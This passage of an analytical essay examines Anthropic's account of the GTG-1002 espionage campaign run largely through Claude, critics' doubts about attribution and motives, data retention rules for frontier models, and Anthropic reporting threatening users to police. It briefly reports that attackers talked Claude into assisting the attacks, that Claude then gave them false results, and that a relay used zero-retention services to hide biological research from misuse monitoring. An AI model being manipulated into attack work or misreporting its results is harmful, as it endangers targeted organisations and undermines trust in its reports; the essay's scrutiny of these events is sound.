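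The working hours are weak evidence. Several countries share China's time zone, a private contractor would keep the same hours, and a careful attacker can fake them. A holiday is more distinctive, but neither man named it. Its date would help, because by Anthropic's timeline the ten-day response should have ended before China's week-long autumn holiday starts on 1 October. The infrastructure is probably the best evidence, but outsiders haven't seen it.

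Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese spies would use a closely monitored American model when they could build their own. She suggested that they wanted the US government to notice. Uren (2025), in *AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China*, accepts Anthropic's account and suggests that the motive was speed and scale, which help attackers who care more about hacking everything than about staying hidden. Graham argued that the group chose Claude because American models were the best available. These explanations seem more likely than Saade's because the group made an effort to disguise its traffic.

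### Ordinary tools and Anthropic's motives

Beaumont also objected that the attackers' techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Anthropic largely agrees about the tools. The group relied mostly on open-source programs that legitimate security testers use, and Graham told Congress that the campaign produced no fundamentally new attack techniques. Anthropic replies that what the attackers achieved was getting AI to coordinate these tools at scale. Michael Coates, a security investor who testified beside Graham, took the same view, but he too relied on Anthropic's report.

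Both sides can be right. If the tools are familiar, organisations with good defences should still be able to catch them. But poorly defended organisations may face many more attacks if one operator can do the work of ten.

Other critics questioned Anthropic's motives. After Senator Chris Murphy responded to the report by calling for tougher AI regulation, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open-source models "regulated out of existence" (The Decoder, *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*). The security researcher Daniel Card called the report "marketing guff". *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had already accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" in October, before the report,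 and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had rejected the charge.

Anthropic said it published the report to help companies, governments and researchers strengthen their defences. But it also benefits from the report, because an account of Claude doing the work of ten hackers advertises what Claude can do. Graham also used the hearing to argue for keeping advanced chips from China, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. There is less support for LeCun's more specific charge about open models. In his opening statement, Graham asked for government testing of models, better sharing of intelligence and more AI tools for defenders, but not for limits on open models. LeCun also had an interest in the dispute, since Meta had built much of its AI strategy on open models.

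Anthropic also reported that the attackers talked Claude into helping them and that Claude then gave them false results, details that a marketing department would probably have left out. Anthropic's interests are a good reason to want outside evidence, but they are weak grounds for concluding that the campaign didn't happen.

### What later evidence adds

Members of Congress mostly treated the report as established fact, and some made claims that went further than the report. Magaziner called the campaign the first known AI-powered attack by the Chinese government "against our country", while Graham's written statement described the targets as foreign governments and global companies. Graham added detail under oath, but none of the four witnesses was a government investigator, so the hearing did not independently confirm the report.

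MITRE has since added the campaign to its ATT&CK catalogue, but the entry probably isn't independent confirmation of Anthropic's account. MITRE cites the same single source for all 26 techniques and sub-techniques it lists, and its descriptions follow Anthropic's report closely. It cites a second source only for the general summary. The entry does provide a mapping of the attack to standard categories that defenders use, which djnn had found missing. MITRE is also a little more cautious than Anthropic about attribution, calling the group a "likely China nexus" actor.

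In September 2026, Anthropic published indicators for other hacking groups, which partly addresses the complaint that it expects outsiders to take its reports on trust. Those indicators don't help anyone check its account of the GTG-1002 campaign, and publishing them makes it harder to defend withholding all of that campaign's indicators from the public.

Anthropic also wrote in September that the methods it had documented in November had "proliferated across every class of actors we investigated", from state services to lone individuals. Publicly available software now reproduces much of the framework that GTG-1002 had to build. In the newer cases, too, people's main role was to choose targets and review the stolen data. These accounts also come from Anthropic, but outsiders can check parts of the newer cases. Together, the cases make it hard to argue that the November report greatly exaggerated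 what AI could do for an attacker, though they can't show whether Claude did 80% of the work in September 2025 or half of it.

The newer report, if anything, weakens the case for attributing the November campaign to a state. In it, Anthropic warns investigators that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind it. One of its examples is a Chinese-speaking group that targeted roughly fifty organisations and included two undergraduates. Anthropic also calls the November case a "suspected state-sponsored campaign", without the earlier "high confidence". That may be loose wording rather than reduced confidence. But unless Anthropic publishes the infrastructure evidence, outsiders can't rule out a contractor or a capable private group.

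## Keeping conversations and reporting users to the police

Investigators need stored conversations to trace a campaign across weeks and accounts. In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic extended how long it stores them, first for consumers and then for businesses.

### The consumer terms of 2025

On 28 August 2025 Anthropic began asking people on its Free, Pro and Max plans whether it could train models on their chats and coding sessions. It would keep chats for five years if the user agreed and for 30 days, as before, if the user declined, according to Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). The five-year period applied only to new or resumed chats and to feedback on Claude's answers. Anthropic also promised not to use deleted conversations in future training. The change did not apply to business, government and education customers or to anyone using the API. Existing users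 had until 28 September to decide, a deadline Anthropic later moved to 8 October. After that, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude.

Anthropic's reasons were that real conversations would make future models better at coding, analysis and reasoning, and would make its misuse detection more accurate and less likely to flag harmless chats. The first is an ordinary commercial reason. The second has some merit, because a classifier also has to learn what innocent requests look like, which it can't learn from banned accounts.

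But Anthropic didn't need this permission for most of its safety work. It also screens the chats of people who decline. Under its privacy rules at the time, it could keep a chat flagged for breaking the Usage Policy for up to two years, and the classifier's scores for up to seven, whatever the user had chosen. Its announcement doesn't explain why better detection requires keeping everyone else's chats for five years. A single setting covers both purposes, so a user who wants to help Anthropic catch fraudsters must also help it build its product.

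The consent screen drew more criticism than the policy. Existing users saw a pop-up with a large "Accept" button and, in smaller print below it, a training switch that was already on. TechCrunch pointed out that people might click "Accept" without noticing they were agreeing to share their data. In Anthropic's defence, it did ask, and users can change the setting at any time. But a switch that is on by default will opt in many people who aren't paying attention, and turning it off later doesn't remove their chats from models already trained on them.

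### Thirty days for the strongest models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering businesses zero data retention for its most capable models. Its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* sets a 30-day retention period for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability, which the company calls Covered Models. The rule applies even to customers who use the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

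Under the June rule, Anthropic's staff may open a stored conversation only if it has been flagged for potential serious harm or the customer asks in writing. A small group of approved reviewers then reads it with tools that prevent copying, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a safety investigation or a legal duty requires keeping it longer.

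Anthropic argues that a provider can't detect misuse split into harmless-looking requests if it discards each request after checking it. OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, accepted the premise, telling reporters that risks often emerge only over multiple interactions, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*.

A hypothetical example shows how much conversation history can help identify attackers. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and attackers are four times as likely as other users to ask a certain kind of question. After one such question, the chance that the account belongs to an attacker is about 1 in 2,500, which is far too low to act on. Eight independent questions of this kind multiply the original odds by 4⁸, or 65,536, making the account more than six times as likely to belong to an attacker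 as not. Real questions aren't independent, so the true gain is smaller, but a system that keeps no record of earlier requests can't combine this evidence at all.

Anthropic's clearest example of what a zero data retention agreement can conceal is a relay that hid biological research. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed work was to take place at a military research institute, so Anthropic investigated. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service. The platform sent its traffic through the United States and used a zero-retention service to hide the content.

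Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks. The operator returned within days, and the scientists kept reaching Claude through partners with zero-retention agreements. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists meant harm.

Stored conversations would probably have helped Anthropic map this network sooner. But the classifier blocked the requests for the grant application without using any stored conversations. And the June rule would not have covered this group, because the group used older models, which eligible customers can still use with zero data retention. The case is therefore better evidence that zero-retention agreements can hide misuse than that the new rule would have stopped this group.

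### Who holds the data now

In a risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular with businesses and could hurt its own business, especially if competitors didn't follow. That makes it hard to dismiss the safety argument as a pretext for collecting data. Anthropic also says it has never trained on business data without explicit permission.

The prediction was right. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms couldn't adopt the models because storing the data would violate privacy rules, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. That probably overstates the law, since the regulation allows a supplier to hold data under a suitable contract. But there were practical obstacles. A company that adds a supplier with access to sensitive data may have to notify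 all its customers and rewrite contracts, and special rules govern who may read legal advice or drug-safety reports.

On 19 August, OpenAI offered these customers an alternative called Private Safety Processing, which it was then testing with early customers (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). The conversations stay on the customer's own systems, or on OpenAI's systems, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated checks look for patterns across conversations. If they find a problem, OpenAI learns its type and severity and can act against the account, but its staff can't read the conversations. Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material are an exception, because US law requires providers to report it.

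Anthropic announced its own version on 1 September. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says more than 100 businesses helped design this version. Customers can store the conversations in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen login details, and alerts go to the customer's security staff.

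The system entered public beta in late November. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that staff at Anthropic and the cloud provider cannot read the conversations, and that the alerts contain no prompts or responses. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud provider runs the safeguards itself.

The 30-day rule remains the default. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models under it, three versions each of Fable and Mythos. Eligible businesses can use the Fable models with zero retention for internal applications while they move to the new system, though Anthropic can withdraw that permission. Smaller customers have less room to negotiate. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that the June policy still applies to non-enterprise subscribers. It adds that Anthropic earns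 most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing to go public.

When the plan leaked in August, *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026) correctly objected that it didn't restore zero retention, because a mandatory copy would still exist. That copy could still be stolen or demanded by a court. But a bank already keeps many sensitive records, and one more encrypted with its own keys is a much smaller risk than a copy held by a supplier.

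A more serious weakness is that the alerts go to the customer. This helps when the customer is a victim. In one case from the September report, criminals used a stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and a prompt alert to the key's owner could have ended the attacks sooner. But an abusive customer, such as the operator behind the virology relay, would be warned that the misuse had been detected. OpenAI says it receives at least a category and a severity rating, while Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention Anthropic receiving anything similar. If it doesn't, its protection against dishonest customers depends on its real-time classifiers and on which customers it admits to the programme. Its investigators will also have less material for future threat reports because they can't read what these customers write.

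### What Anthropic may tell the police

People with personal Claude accounts can't keep their chats from Anthropic's reviewers this way. If a reviewer finds a threat of violence, banning the account does little to prevent the violence, because the person can carry it out without Claude.

Under the privacy policy in force since 10 September 2026, Anthropic may share personal data with law enforcement if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *‘You are never truly anonymous’*).

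This disclosure is voluntary, unlike answering a legal demand. When police have a search warrant, they already suspect someone, a judge has reviewed their reasons, and the company must comply or contest the order. When Anthropic reports a user on its own initiative, the suspicion starts with the company, and no judge has reviewed it. Threats also differ from child sexual abuse material, which the law requires providers to report.

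Anthropic's policy is worded more broadly than the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act, the main US law on when online services may hand over users' messages. The exception covers emergencies involving danger of death or serious physical injury. The policy also covers serious harm to property and doesn't require an emergency. It isn't clear that the act applies to chats with an AI model, so for now the company's own judgement may be the main limit on what it reports.

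### The San Francisco and Florida reports

Two cases became public in 2026. In both, Anthropic made the report as a company. Claude did not contact the police itself.

The first concerned a man in San Francisco who told Claude he had bought a semi-automatic rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". Anthropic reported him to the city's police. He told a journalist from *The San Francisco Standard* that he had been joking. Daniel Boguslaw, who retold the Standard's story in *The American Prospect* in September, adds that Anthropic refused to show the police the messages, citing an internal policy.

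In the second case, a woman in Florida allegedly wrote to Claude on 26 September that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The next day she wrote that she had a new gun. According to the arrest report, Anthropic's monitoring detected the statements, and a human review team judged them severe enough to report. Deputies arrested her at home without incident. According to the sheriff, she later said that she uses AI like a diary.

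Prosecutors charged her on 30 September under a Florida law against written threats of mass shootings or terrorism. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, describes the charge as a second-degree felony. The court appointed a public defender and set her arraignment, the hearing at which a defendant answers the charge, for 2 November. According to Constantin, Anthropic had not commented publicly on the case by early October.

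Anthropic has probably made more reports than these. A Tom's Hardware headline, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026), describes the Florida conversation as at least the third of its kind to reach police since August. Boguslaw writes that Anthropic now routinely reports threats to police departments across the country.

The police seem to have received different information in the two cases. The Florida arrest report dates the messages and describes their content, so the deputies evidently learned what she had written. In San Francisco, officers had only Anthropic's description. Boguslaw thinks Anthropic's refusal to share the messages makes the case worse, since it accused a man over his words and then withheld them. The refusal can also be defended as protecting privacy, because the police would need a court order to read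 someone's chats. But an officer can't tell a joke from a threat without seeing the exact words and what came before them. If a message is alarming enough for Anthropic to name the user, it should probably hand over that message and the lines around it, and require a legal demand for everything else.

### When should a company call the police?

The best argument for reporting is a case in which OpenAI didn't report a user who later killed eight people. The company banned the user's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over messages about gun violence. Its staff considered telling the police, but the company decided that the messages didn't show a credible and imminent threat. The user carried out the attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. A report might not have prevented the killings, but the police would have had about eight months to investigate the user.

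According to the police, the Florida messages named a target and mentioned a new gun. A neighbour who had heard the same two statements would have had good reason to call the police. Anthropic was probably the only party able to report them. It couldn't know that the woman regarded Claude as a diary, and people sometimes mean what they write in diaries.

Deciding what to report is harder for a company than for a neighbour because the company sees far more messages. Suppose reviewers see 10,000 violent messages in a month, each from a different person, and ten of the writers mean what they say. If the reviewers report nine of those ten and wrongly report only 2% of the others, the police receive nine real warnings and about 200 false ones. These numbers are invented, but the ratio of false warnings to real ones will be roughly this lopsided whenever real attackers are rare. Each false warning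 may bring armed officers to the home of someone who was joking, writing fiction or going through a crisis.

A stricter threshold, such as OpenAI's requirement of a credible and imminent threat, reduces false reports but misses some people who are months away from acting. No threshold avoids both errors, and Anthropic hasn't published one that shows users how it balances the two. The phrase "serious harm" describes what a report is meant to prevent, but not how likely the harm must be.

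Therapists face a similar choice under clearer rules. Since the *Tarasoff* ruling of 1976, therapists in California have had a duty to protect an identifiable person whom a patient seriously threatens. But a therapist knows the patient and can ask what they meant, whereas Anthropic's reviewers read text from a stranger. Patients can also find out the rule before they speak. People tell Claude things they would tell nobody else, and if they come to believe an angry sentence could lead to an arrest, some will stop. That could include people Claude would have talked out of violence with a calm answer. Nobody seems to have measured the size of this effect, and the sheriff's warning that users are "never truly anonymous" will presumably increase it.

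The San Francisco case raises a further problem because the threat was against Anthropic's own chief executive. Boguslaw describes the company's approach as "pre-crime" policing without due process. He cites a job advertisement that lists activism among the threats to investigate, alongside terrorism and crime, and an interview in which Anthropic's security staff describe rerouting an executive around a protest. In July Anthropic told The Wall Street Journal that it tracks concerning behaviour over time through a "person-of-interest process". The Journal reported that Anthropic's security staff had already been tracking several people involved in incidents the company took to the police.

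Some of this evidence is weaker than Boguslaw suggests. The protest warning came from Samdesk, an outside company that sells risk alerts, and the article doesn't show that security staff search Claude conversations for critics. Anyone who receives a threat may report it, and a company shouldn't be expected to wait when someone claiming to own a rifle has threatened its chief executive.

But Anthropic has a conflict of interest here that it didn't have in Florida. It owns the record of what the user wrote, decides whether that counts as a threat, and employs the person threatened. It may well judge messages about its own staff more harshly than similar ones about a stranger. The company could reduce this risk by having an outside lawyer review reports of threats to its staff, within hours if necessary, and by applying the same written threshold it uses for threats to anyone else.
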